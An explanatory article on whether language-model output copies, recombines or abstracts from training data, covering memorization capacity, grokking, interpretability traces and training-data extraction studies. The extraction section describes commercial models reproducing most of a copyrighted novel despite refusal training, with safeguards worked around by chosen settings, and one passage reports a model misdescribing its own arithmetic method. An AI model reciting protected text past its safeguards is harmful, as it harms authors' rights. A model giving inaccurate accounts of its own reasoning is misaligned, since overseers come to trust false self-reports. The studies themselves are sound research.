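# How much of language model output is recombined training data and how much is new abstraction

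## What counts as copying, recombining and abstracting

A large language model is a program that produces text after training on a very large collection of existing text, called its training corpus. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Some of their output copies text from the corpus, some recombines familiar material, and some may come from general rules that the model learned from many examples. These proportions matter for copyright law, for how far users should trust an answer, and for predicting what a model will do in a situation its corpus does not contain.

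Training corpora are too large for intuition to be much help. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data of its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens for one of them. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word.

### Predicting the next token

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network) to make the token that actually followed a little more probable. It repeats this process across the whole corpus.

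Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Take the probability that the model gave to "chocolate" after "I really like", do the same for every other token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum and a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01, so a lower loss means better prediction. Researchers also call this loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

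Generation uses the same probabilities. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, which will probably rate "time" as the most likely token after "once upon a". A separate sampling procedure picks a token, adds it to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model and repeats. If the procedure always takes the most likely token, the same prompt always yields the same output. Most procedures add some randomness, so a prompt may produce a stored passage on one run and something else on the next. Anything the model reuses has to come from its weights, because it does not search its training corpus during generation.

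Developers then train the model further. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a second stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. Text from these later stages can also reappear in the model's output, although there is far less of it. For OLMo, it amounts to 1.6 billion tokens, under 0.04% of the total.

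### From copy to abstraction

Addition is a good test case because anyone can check the answer and no corpus could hold more than a small fraction of the possible sums. There are 8.1 quadrillion ordered pairs of eight-digit numbers. Even if each of OLMo's 4.6 trillion tokens began a different one of these sums, the corpus would cover only about one pair in 1,750. A sum picked at random, such as 48,213,907 + 36,570,458 = 84,784,365, is almost certainly absent.

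| Step | What the model writes | What the training corpus contains |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | 12 + 7 = 19 | The same line |
| Near-copy | A paragraph explaining 12 + 7, with a few words changed | The original paragraph |
| Filled template | "Anna has 12 pears and buys 7 more, so she has 19." | Many exercises with this wording, other names and other fruit, and the fact that 12 + 7 = 19 |
| New combination of known parts under a known rule | 48,213,907 + 36,570,458 = 84,784,365 | All the one-digit sums and many worked examples of carrying, but not this sum |
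| General procedure on an unfamiliar input | eicbdjah + dgfhaefi = iehiedgf, after a prompt that makes the letters a to j stand for 0 to 9 | Additions in ordinary digits only |

Recombination here means putting together parts and patterns from the training data into a whole that does not appear in it. Abstraction means a learned rule or procedure that gives correct answers on inputs unlike any of the examples it was learned from.

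Copying can be exact or nearly exact. When OLMo solved a combinatorics problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, it wrote out the formula for choosing 4 things from 10 and the result, 210. Liu and colleagues found that line verbatim in the model's post-training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann reprint an exhibit from the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI in which GPT-4 continued an article about taxi licences almost word for word. It changed "Its signature yellow cabs" to "its yellow cabs" and "fund priorities" to "fund key initiatives", and it dropped two sentences. A test that requires an exact match would stop at each change and report several short copies, although a reader would see one long copy.

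Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a model has memorized a text when someone can reconstruct an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of the text from the model. Memorization can also mean, more broadly, that the model holds more information about a particular text than general knowledge of language and the world would predict, an amount researchers can express in bits. Extraction means getting the text out of the model.

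Copying, recombining and abstracting have no sharp boundaries between them. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes 2024 work on "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces a passage together from many training sequences that only partly overlap. The result may look like a copy of one document even though no single document supplied it.

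Adding with letters in place of digits is a harder test of abstraction than adding longer numbers. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites experiments in which models that added well in ordinary digits did badly with unfamiliar symbols, or gave different answers for A + B and B + A. What those models had learned worked on new numbers but depended on the usual notation, so it counts as recombination on this scale.

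### Why there is no single percentage

Someone who asks how much of an output is new may be asking about its words, its ideas, its causes or the abilities behind it. For the eight-digit sum, the answer depends on which of these they mean.

A long number can be new as a whole even if every two-digit piece of it appears in the training data, so even whether a model copied its wording depends on the length of the pieces one looks up. Tools that display matches have to set arbitrary rules for what to show. OLMoTrace highlights passages of a model's answer that also occur in its training data. The number of passages it keeps equals 5% of the answer's length in tokens, and it prefers long passages with rare words. The amount of highlighting therefore doesn't measure how much the model copied.

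The idea in the sum is old, since schools have taught column addition for centuries. A story can reuse old wording even if its plot is new. OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien with the line "I'm going on an adventure", which had already appeared in fan fiction about *The Hobbit*.

It is harder still to tell which training documents made an output more likely. Liu and colleagues warn against concluding from a verbatim match that a document had this effect. OLMo may have reproduced the line about choosing 4 from 10, or it may have worked out the number and arrived at the same characters, and the match would look identical in both cases. Nor does the absence of a match show that a document had no effect. Thousands of arithmetic worksheets may have shaped the weights that produce 84,784,365, even if none of them contains that number.

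One right answer does not show that a model can add in general. A model writes a number from left to right, but carries move from right to left, so before writing each digit it must work out whether a carry will arrive from the columns to the right. The experiments in *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) indicate that models take only the next column into account. This shortcut usually works for adding two numbers, because a column that totals 10 or more always produces a carry and one that totals 8 or less never does. Only when the total is exactly 9, which happens for one in ten pairs of random digits, does the carry depend on columns further to the right.

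No column in 48,213,907 + 36,570,458 totals 9, so the shortcut gets every digit right. If the 0 in the first number were a 4, the tens column would total 9, and a model relying on the shortcut would have to guess the hundreds digit. When four numbers are added, carries can be as large as 3 and more column totals leave the carry uncertain. The study found that accuracy fell substantially on these sums. A user who saw only the original sum could not tell whether the model had used the shortcut or real column addition.

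This line expresses an existing idea in an entirely new string of words. Its causes are spread over an unknown number of documents, and the ability behind it could be either of two procedures. Averaging these answers would produce a meaningless number. Saying that the model only learns "patterns" doesn't help either, because, as Cooper and Grimmelmann point out, a sufficiently detailed pattern can describe anything perfectly, including a particular newspaper article.

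### Stochastic parrots and compressors

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) give the best-known statement of the sceptical view in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how the forms combine and without reference to meaning. They argue that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that a corpus contains only the forms, so training on it gives no access to the meanings. In their view, readers supply the meaning themselves, because people are used to inferring what a speaker intends and do so even when the text has no speaker. The paper also cites studies in which models of the time scored well on tests of understanding by relying on accidental cues in the questions, which careful changes to the test data could remove.

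On this view, models can still stitch together new strings rather than only repeat whole sentences, and the eight-digit sum could be one of those strings. It is less clear what the view implies about a correct sum. The Student Life's article *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* quotes Bender telling an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". As a claim about frequency, this is false for arithmetic. A random guess at an eight-digit sum would be right about once in a hundred million tries. Even on shorter sums, guessing cannot explain the results in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), where four open base models, with no training after pretraining, scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition. A more charitable reading, which is compatible with high accuracy on sums, is that next-token prediction does not train models specifically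 to be truthful, so a model is right when its training text makes the right answer likely.

The opposite view is that predicting text well enough forces a model to learn the structure behind the text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writes that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large corpus. The two are equivalent because the more probable a model makes the next token, the fewer bits it takes to record that token. Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, makes this precise by proving that any next-token predictor can be converted into an order-preserving compression algorithm, and vice versa, with the error changing by at most 2.

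Addition shows why compression should favour rules. Storing the answer to one eight-digit sum takes about 27 bits, so a table of all 8.1 quadrillion answers would take about 27 petabytes. LLaMA 3 70B, one of the models that scored 100% in *Modular Arithmetic*, takes up about 140 gigabytes in the usual format. If a corpus contains only a handful of sums, memorising them might take the least space. Once there are millions, the table of one-digit sums plus a rule for carrying takes far less space than the separate answers, and the rule covers sums outside the corpus with no extra storage.

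The argument's weak point is that the simplest rule may not be the correct one. Looking one column ahead for a carry predicts most two-number sums correctly, so a model that does this gains little more by learning to carry in full. Pass's theorem does not solve this problem, because it equates prediction with compression but does not identify which regularities a given compressor has found.

Even if its premise about form and meaning is correct, the parrot argument also leaves open whether a model has learned general procedures. Column addition is an operation on forms, and a pocket calculator can add any two numbers that fit on its display without access to their meaning. Experiments can test whether a model combines forms "haphazardly" or has learned such procedures.

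### What to compare against

Every such experiment needs a baseline, because text can be predictable or familiar without being copied. Completing "once upon a" with "time" is not evidence that a model has stored any particular fairy tale.

One remedy is to run the same test on text the model never saw. If a model does as well on sums missing from the corpus as on equally hard sums that appear in it, its answers don't depend on having seen those sums. Memorization researchers build matched comparisons on this principle. Developers also use unseen text to track progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyse the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code, held out from training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Storing more of the training corpus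 word for word could not by itself cause such a drop on held-out code. But new code resembles old code, so either better recombination or better abstraction could lower the loss.

The other remedy is to compare the model's output with human writing. People repeat stock phrases too, so a count of familiar phrases in the output is hard to interpret without the same count for a person's text on the same subject. The human text must be absent from the corpus, or it will match perfectly.

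Text that a model reproduces may also come from the prompt rather than the training data. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the *New York Times* suit by saying that one could find the day's lead article on a toothpick, given exact enough instructions for where to look and how to translate the measurements. The instructions would then contain the article. Gan and colleagues describe a measure that addresses this problem by counting a text as memorized only if a prompt much shorter than the text can make the model produce it.

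How well we should expect a model to do on a new task depends on whether it copies, recombines or uses an abstract procedure. If it copies, it will be reliable only where the corpus contains the answer. If it recombines, it should also handle new arrangements of parts and rules that the corpus covers well. An abstract procedure works in more cases, but we can't predict where it will fail without knowing which procedure the model learned, as the sum with a 9 in the tens column shows.

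## How much text the weights can store, and when general procedures replace it

A model can recite a text only if its weights hold enough information to rebuild it, so the size of the weights limits how much text it can copy. Researchers estimate this limit by measuring how many bits a model can store per parameter (an adjustable number in the network, nearly always a weight).

### Counting memorized bits

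A model may calculate a sum or recall it, so its output alone does not prove that it stored the answer. To address this, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, compare the model under study, called the target model, with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of language and the world. A text's "unintended memorization" is how many more bits the target model saves than the reference model when encoding the text.

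A text to which a model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to encode, so the measure needs only the two models' probabilities:

memorized bits = log₂ max(*p* target, *p* reference) − log₂ *p* reference

Suppose the reference model needs 160 bits to encode a 64-token passage and the target model needs 40. The target model has then memorized 120 bits of the passage. If the target model needs 160 bits or more, it has memorized none. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that contains the question "What is 2 to the power of 100?" and its 31-digit answer. A reference model that can do the arithmetic gives that answer a high probability, so the measure doesn't count a similarly high probability from the target model as memorization.

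The count depends heavily on the reference model. A weak reference model predicts ordinary text badly, so the measure counts general knowledge as memorization. If the reference model has memorized a famous speech, the measure makes the opposite error, and the target model's recitation of the speech scores close to zero. In experiments on web text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on all of the target model's data and more. They first removed duplicate passages, which made it unlikely that a reference model had memorized any particular passage, but real corpora contain many duplicates.

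Random strings make it possible to measure storage separately from generalization, because no general pattern helps predict them. Morris and colleagues drew each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits and each 64-token string carried 704. If a model could encode the strings in fewer bits, it must have stored information about them. The researchers trained models of about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of strings. Each model stored the small sets completely, but beyond a certain size the total amount stored stopped growing. One model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. Across models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

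Increasing the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average amount of data stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models did not use most of the extra bits to store data.

Other experiments give lower figures. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on made-up facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France). Each model had to get every fact right and could see each one up to 40,000 times. On the larger sets of facts, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. The paper also describes experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times but only 1 bit after 100 times. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and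 Reddy (2026) used random strings of 100 binary digits, some repeated far more often than others, and measured 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter.

All these groups describe capacity as roughly proportional to the number of parameters, except Basareh and colleagues, who argue that it grows faster. In their experiments, the width of the network had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. A one-layer model with 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table (the list of numbers that represents each token) learned 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits. That is 152 bits for each of those parameters, far more than a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must have been in the embedding table, which made up 99% of the model. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, capacity levelled off at about 2 bits each. The proportional rule therefore still looks like a fair approximation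 for a whole model.

### Room for a thousandth of the corpus, or for 100,000 books

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits,

or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread evenly over the corpus, that is about 0.002 bits per token. If ordinary text carries 2.5 bits per token, which corresponds to a loss of 1.73, the model has room for less than a thousandth of what it was trained on.

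The same capacity could store many whole books if it were concentrated on a small share of the training texts. A book of 100,000 tokens at 2.5 bits each takes 250,000 bits, so 28.8 billion bits would hold about 115,000 books. The total would be 64,000 books at 2 bits per parameter and 16,000 at 0.5 bits. A low average is therefore consistent with the finding, which Nguyen and colleagues mention, that some commercial models can recite much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its first few tokens.

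These figures are rough upper limits. The random-string experiments stopped at 20 million parameters, so applying their result to 8 billion means extrapolating by a factor of 400. A useful model also needs weights for grammar, facts and procedures, so it can't use all of them to store books.

Repetition and model size both affect which texts a model memorizes. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer presentations to memorize a string. They also replaced all the training strings with new random ones partway through training. Accuracy fell to chance and then recovered much faster than it had first risen, although the new strings had nothing in common with the old ones. The models had become better at storing strings in general. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new strings after a single presentation, where a string counted as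 memorized if 90% of its digits were right. However, models that learned the second set lost the first. A text that appears once in a corpus may therefore leave a usable copy in the weights, but later training can overwrite it.

### When the data no longer fit

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with 64-token passages from the web. Unlike random strings, these passages share words, grammar and facts, so a model can save space by learning what they have in common. With small training sets, the models mostly memorized. They did worse on unseen text as the amount of data approached their capacity, but once the data exceeded that capacity, their loss on unseen text fell quickly.

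Researchers call this pattern double descent because the loss on unseen text falls, rises and then falls again. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to share information between passages, and that this sharing produces general knowledge. Their matched comparison supports this explanation. When they prompted models with the first 32 tokens of a passage, models trained on very small sets completed every training passage exactly. Models trained on the largest sets completed training passages hardly more often than unseen ones, so their successful completions were a sign of predictable text. Their formula also implies that, for an average passage, a modern model's loss cannot be used to tell whether the passage was in the corpus.

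A model can also switch from stored answers to a general rule late in training, on a fixed set of data. The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 = 37, because the count starts again at 113. A model trained on half of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers may soon answer all of those correctly while doing no better than chance, one in 113, on the other half. If training continues long enough, accuracy on the unseen pairs can climb to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is known as "grokking", after work by Power and colleagues in 2022.

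*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) summarizes later research on the switch from memorized answers to a general rule. Nanda and colleagues analyzed models trained on modular addition and found that they represented numbers as waves. Waves repeat, as the hours on a clock do, so combining two of them gives a sum that wraps around as modular addition requires. This mechanism began to form before accuracy on unseen pairs improved, so the change is more gradual than it appears from the accuracy scores. Varma and colleagues explained why the rule eventually replaces the memorized answers. A model memorizes answers quickly, but the rule gets the same results with smaller weights, so weight decay, a common training setting that keeps shrinking the weights, gradually moves the model toward the rule.

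A model with room for the whole table does not always memorize it first. Song and Ye tested this, mainly on modular division, which reverses multiplication on the same kind of clock. With 113 numbers and half of the pairs in training, the answers amount to about 43,000 bits. Their models could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so a model needed roughly 55,000 parameters to hold them all. Models in a range of sizes above that threshold learned the rule without any delay.

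Learning speed mattered more than storage capacity. For each model size, Song and Ye measured how long a model took to memorize random answers containing the same amount of information, and how long it took to master division on unseen pairs. Larger models were faster at both, but memorizing sped up more. Small models therefore learned the rule before they could memorize the whole table of answers, while large models memorized the table first and showed grokking. The model size at which the two times were equal ranked ten clocks almost perfectly by where grokking began, although it began in models about a third smaller than predicted. The fitted curves also implied that on clocks with more than about 168 numbers, no model size would show grokking every time, because the table takes too long to memorize. This held for clocks with 193, 197 and 199 numbers, but there were five exceptions on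 clocks with between 173 and 191 numbers.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, object more broadly to the idea that models memorize until they are full and only then generalize. They invented a language with 60 words in six categories and a fixed word order. A six-word sentence takes 35.4 bits to encode without any knowledge of the language and 20.9 bits with perfect knowledge of its grammar. A model can get below 20.9 bits only by storing which sentences it has seen. Early in training, the number of bits needed for familiar and unfamiliar sentences fell together towards 20.9. The largest model got below 20.9 bits on familiar sentences only later, during about 128 passes through the same million sentences, and its predictions for unfamiliar ones got much worse. The smallest model stayed close to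 20.9 bits throughout.

These results are compatible if a model first learns whatever is quicker to learn. An artificial grammar is simple, and its regularities appear in every sentence. The regularities of web text are much harder to find, so a small set of passages may be easier to memorize. The 8-billion-parameter model was pretrained on trillions of tokens, which by the estimates above contain about 1,300 times more information than it can store. Since it cannot memorize everything, most of the improvement in loss should come from learning general patterns, though texts that recur many times are still worth storing.

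A model will not necessarily use a regularity in its training data. Basareh and colleagues also built sets of facts with a pattern, such as sibling relations that always hold in both directions, or pairs of facts about parents that imply a third about a grandparent. From 360 facts upwards, these sets fitted into smaller models than random facts did, but only after an extensive search for good training settings. When the team adjusted only the learning rate and batch size, the patterned facts needed models just as large as the random ones.

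### Why rare facts still have to be stored

No general rule can predict the birthplace of a minor official whom the corpus mentions only once. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) showed that a system may have to memorize such cases to reach the best possible accuracy, even though most of them will never be useful again.

His argument concerns classification, in which a system learns to attach labels to examples. He assumes that the examples come from many small groups, such as photographs of one species of bird from one angle, and that the system can't label a group reliably until it has seen a member of it. In a training set of *n* examples, some groups will appear exactly once. If such a group makes up about 1/*n* of all the data, it will probably come up again, and the stored label will help with new examples. If the group is far rarer, storing the label wastes space.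 The system can't tell from a single example which kind of group it belongs to, so it has to memorize the useless examples as well to avoid missing the useful ones.

Feldman calls a label memorized if the system gets it right when trained on the full data but probably would not if that example were removed. He gives a numerical example with 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only member of their group in the sample. Each of these that the system fails to fit raises its error rate by an average of 0.47/50,000. With ten possible labels, the best achievable error is about 15%, and ignoring the single examples would raise it by about 7 percentage points.

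The theorem is about labels, whereas a language model produces text. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets. Even if they do apply, they require a model to store only the official's birthplace, not the sentence in which it appeared. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument, suggesting that memorizing rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of them.

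### Removing the weights behind recitation

If stored passages and general abilities depend on different parts of the weights, it should be possible to remove one and keep most of the other. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this with OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

Merullo and colleagues' method relies on how sharply the loss curves upwards when the weights change in a particular direction. For a single memorized passage, the curve is steep in some directions, because a small change to the weights that store the passage stops the model from reciting it correctly. But each passage depends on different directions, so these directions look almost flat when the curvature is averaged over many texts. Directions that matter for many texts remain curved in the average. The researchers estimated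 the average curvature from about 20 million tokens, split the weights of three late layers into components, and deleted the flattest ones.

Before the edit, the model completed 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages exactly. Afterwards it completed 3.4%. For memorized historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Score after the edit, as a share of the original score |
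|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The separation was not clean. Loss on other text rose by about 0.18, so the deleted components had also helped with ordinary prediction.

The losses in factual recall fit Feldman's account. After the edit, accuracy hardly changed on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the rarest ones, such as a company's chief executive. Facts that many texts repeat may be supported by the shared directions that the edit did not change.

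Arithmetic is harder to interpret. In one school problem about the sheep in three cities, the edited model's reasoning matched the original model's word for word until the last step, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorized many arithmetic problems, or that exact calculation may require specialized machinery that other tasks rarely use. A general procedure for addition would also have low average curvature if few texts required it, so low curvature doesn't prove memorization.

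Merullo and colleagues edited only the feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, and left the attention layers, which move information between positions, unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues also found stored strings in the feed-forward layers. When they restored the old feed-forward weights of a model that had forgotten its first set of random strings, its recall of those strings rose above chance again.

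### Tracing single answers

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, produces individual answers. They built a replacement model that substitutes 30 million "features" for the neurons in the feed-forward layers. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". They traced which features led to an answer, then tested the explanation by suppressing or swapping those features in the original model.

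When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The trace showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. A direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin was also active, so the answer drew on both a stored association and a combination of two facts. *ADAG* (2026) reports very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B. However, models still fail on many two-step questions.

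For 36 + 59, the model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used a stored table of one-digit sums, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. The same table entry was also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. The model used it to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

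Here the model had memorized the table but could apply it across very different kinds of text. This may help explain why arithmetic suffered when Merullo and colleagues deleted rarely used components, though the two teams studied different models. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had found 95, its answer described carrying the one, as taught in school, which was not the method it had used. The model probably learned to give this answer from explanations in its training data, and developed the method it used during training without anyone describing it.

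The researchers also had the model write a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to improvise the line and look for a rhyme at the end. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In a test on 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the end of the first line, and in 70% of cases the model ended the next line with that word. A model trained to predict one token at a time can therefore choose a later word first and build a sentence towards it. This is hard to reconcile with the view that output is a chain of likely next words, though it does not show that the resulting line is original.

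Each of these explanations comes from a simplified copy of the model that leaves out how the attention layers weight different tokens. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The traces show that one model sometimes combines facts, reuses a procedure or plans ahead, but a sample selected this way can't be used to estimate how often it does so in ordinary use.

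## Recovering training text from a model

Extraction tests can measure copying on a large scale because they use only the text a model writes or the probabilities it assigns. A researcher gives the model the beginning of a training text and checks whether it continues with the original words, and a program can repeat this for thousands of texts. Tracing the features behind an answer takes a lot of work and often fails, so it can't measure copying on that scale.

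### Fifty tokens in, fifty tokens out

The standard test splits a 100-token passage from the training corpus in half. The model receives the first 50 tokens (the prefix), or about 38 English words, and continues the text by always choosing the most likely next token. The passage counts as extracted if the first 50 tokens the model generates exactly match the second half of the passage (the suffix). Many developers publish the share of passages extracted this way when they release a model.

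The standard test records a single yes-or-no outcome, which leaves out how close the model came. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the sentence about "careless people" near the end of *The Great Gatsby*. With some randomness in the choice of tokens, Meta's Llama 1 30B finishes the sentence perfectly on some runs and garbles it on others.

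Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore compute the chance of the exact continuation. It is the product of 50 probabilities:

p(suffix) = p(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × p(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × p(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

The researcher can feed the model the whole passage and read off the probability it gave to each actual next token, without having it generate any text. This takes no more compute than the standard test.

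An exact match is likely only if the model gives every correct token a probability close to 100%. At 90% per token, the probability of the whole 50-token suffix is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 98% per token, it is 36%. Llama 1 30B gives the *Gatsby* suffix a probability of 35.2%, so it needs about three tries on average to produce the sentence. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was trained mostly on synthetic text, would need more than 62 tries.

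If a model produces a suffix with probability *p* on each try, the chance of getting it at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, it takes 299 tries to reach a 95% chance. The same measure can therefore describe both text that comes out almost every time and text that a user would see only after many tries.

### From 600 passages to 30 million

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) was the first extraction study of a large language model. The team had GPT-2 generate text, looked for passages to which the model gave a high probability, and confirmed about 600 as training data. Many other candidates were false positives, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or "I love you" repeated, which any competent model can continue. To filter these out, the team compared GPT-2's probability for each passage with a smaller model's,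 or with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink the passage, and kept only the passages whose probability was unexpectedly high by that comparison.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that the rate at which models recite training text rose with the size of the model, the number of copies of a passage in the corpus, and the length of the prompt. All three relationships were log-linear, so each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points. The pattern was more complicated across different families of models.

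An extraction rate depends on the length of the prompts used in the test as well as on the model. A model that fails to continue a passage when prompted with 50 tokens of it may succeed when given several hundred.

The number of recovered passages also depends on how much text researchers generate. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) generated a billion tokens from each of several open models and searched for matches in the training data. GPT-Neo, with 6 billion parameters, produced 591,475 different 50-token sequences from its corpus. With 500 times as much text, they found more than 30 million. The earlier total of 600 passages was due far more to the size of the search than to any limit on what a model stores.

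### One book almost whole, another hardly at all

Averages over a corpus are a poor guide to any particular text. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues examined 50 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They used open-weight models, whose weights are published, so anyone can compute the probabilities the models assign to text. They started a new 100-token passage every 10 characters, which produced about 27,000 overlapping tests for *The Great Gatsby* alone.

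The table shows how much of two novels could be recovered from three models. A piece of text counts as recovered if at least one 50-token suffix covering it reached the stated probability.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at 50% or more | The same book, at 1% or more | *Sandman Slim*, at 50% or more | The same book, at 1% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.26% | 90.89% | 0.12% | 0.38% |
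| Llama 1 65B | 4.40% | 25.48% | 0.10% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.08% | 0.40% | 0.26% | 0.34% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter* and almost none of the other novel. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues had expected models to memorize more of popular books because other websites repeat their text, which fits the earlier finding about repetition. But Pythia's training data also included *Harry Potter*, and the model reproduced almost none of it. Pythia is much smaller, though size cannot explain all the differences between models. DeepSeek V1 67B memorized far less of the book than Llama models of similar size, and Llama 1 30B gave the *Gatsby* sentence a higher probability than the larger Llama 1 65B did.

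The researchers also tried to get *Harry Potter* out of Llama 3.1 70B in one continuous run. They gave it the first line of chapter one and had it continue from its own output, 50 tokens at a time. They supplied the chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of each chapter, and used a search method that compares several possible continuations. This produced a nearly complete copy of the original, with a word-level similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

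Most of the 50 books resembled *Sandman Slim*. The team chose them to show variation, so their results can't be generalized to all of Books3. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) mention estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of sequences in their training data overall. By the capacity figures in the previous section, a modern model can store less than a thousandth of its corpus, so the higher estimates are plausible for such a model only if many of the sequences are duplicates or easy to predict.

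### Commercial models

A company that sells access to a model usually trains it to refuse requests for copyrighted books and may also filter its output. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four such models in August and September 2025. The researchers supplied the opening words of a book, asked for the exact continuation, and kept asking for more.

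Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied with the plain opening request for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers recovered 76.8% of the book from Gemini and 70.3% from Grok, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. The longest passage from Gemini was 9,070 words, far too long to be a coincidence or a common phrase.

These figures come from a favourable case. Most experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, recovered 10% or less. Each figure comes from a single run, with settings that differed between models, so the results are not a ranking of the models. Gemini's safeguards interrupted some early runs, and its 76.8% comes from settings the team chose to recover as much as possible. An ordinary user would probably recover less.

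As a check, Ahmed and colleagues also tested the four models on a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all of them had finished training. None could continue the novel's opening with its actual text.

The models also wrote thousands of words that matched no passage of a book but kept its characters, plot elements and themes. For example, in *A Game of Thrones*, a tall, gaunt figure with "flesh pale as milk" steps out of a dark wood, and GPT-4.1 wrote of a tall, gaunt shadow with "armor pale as bone". The extraction score for this text was zero, although a reader of the novel would immediately recognize the scene.

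### Comparing with text the model never saw

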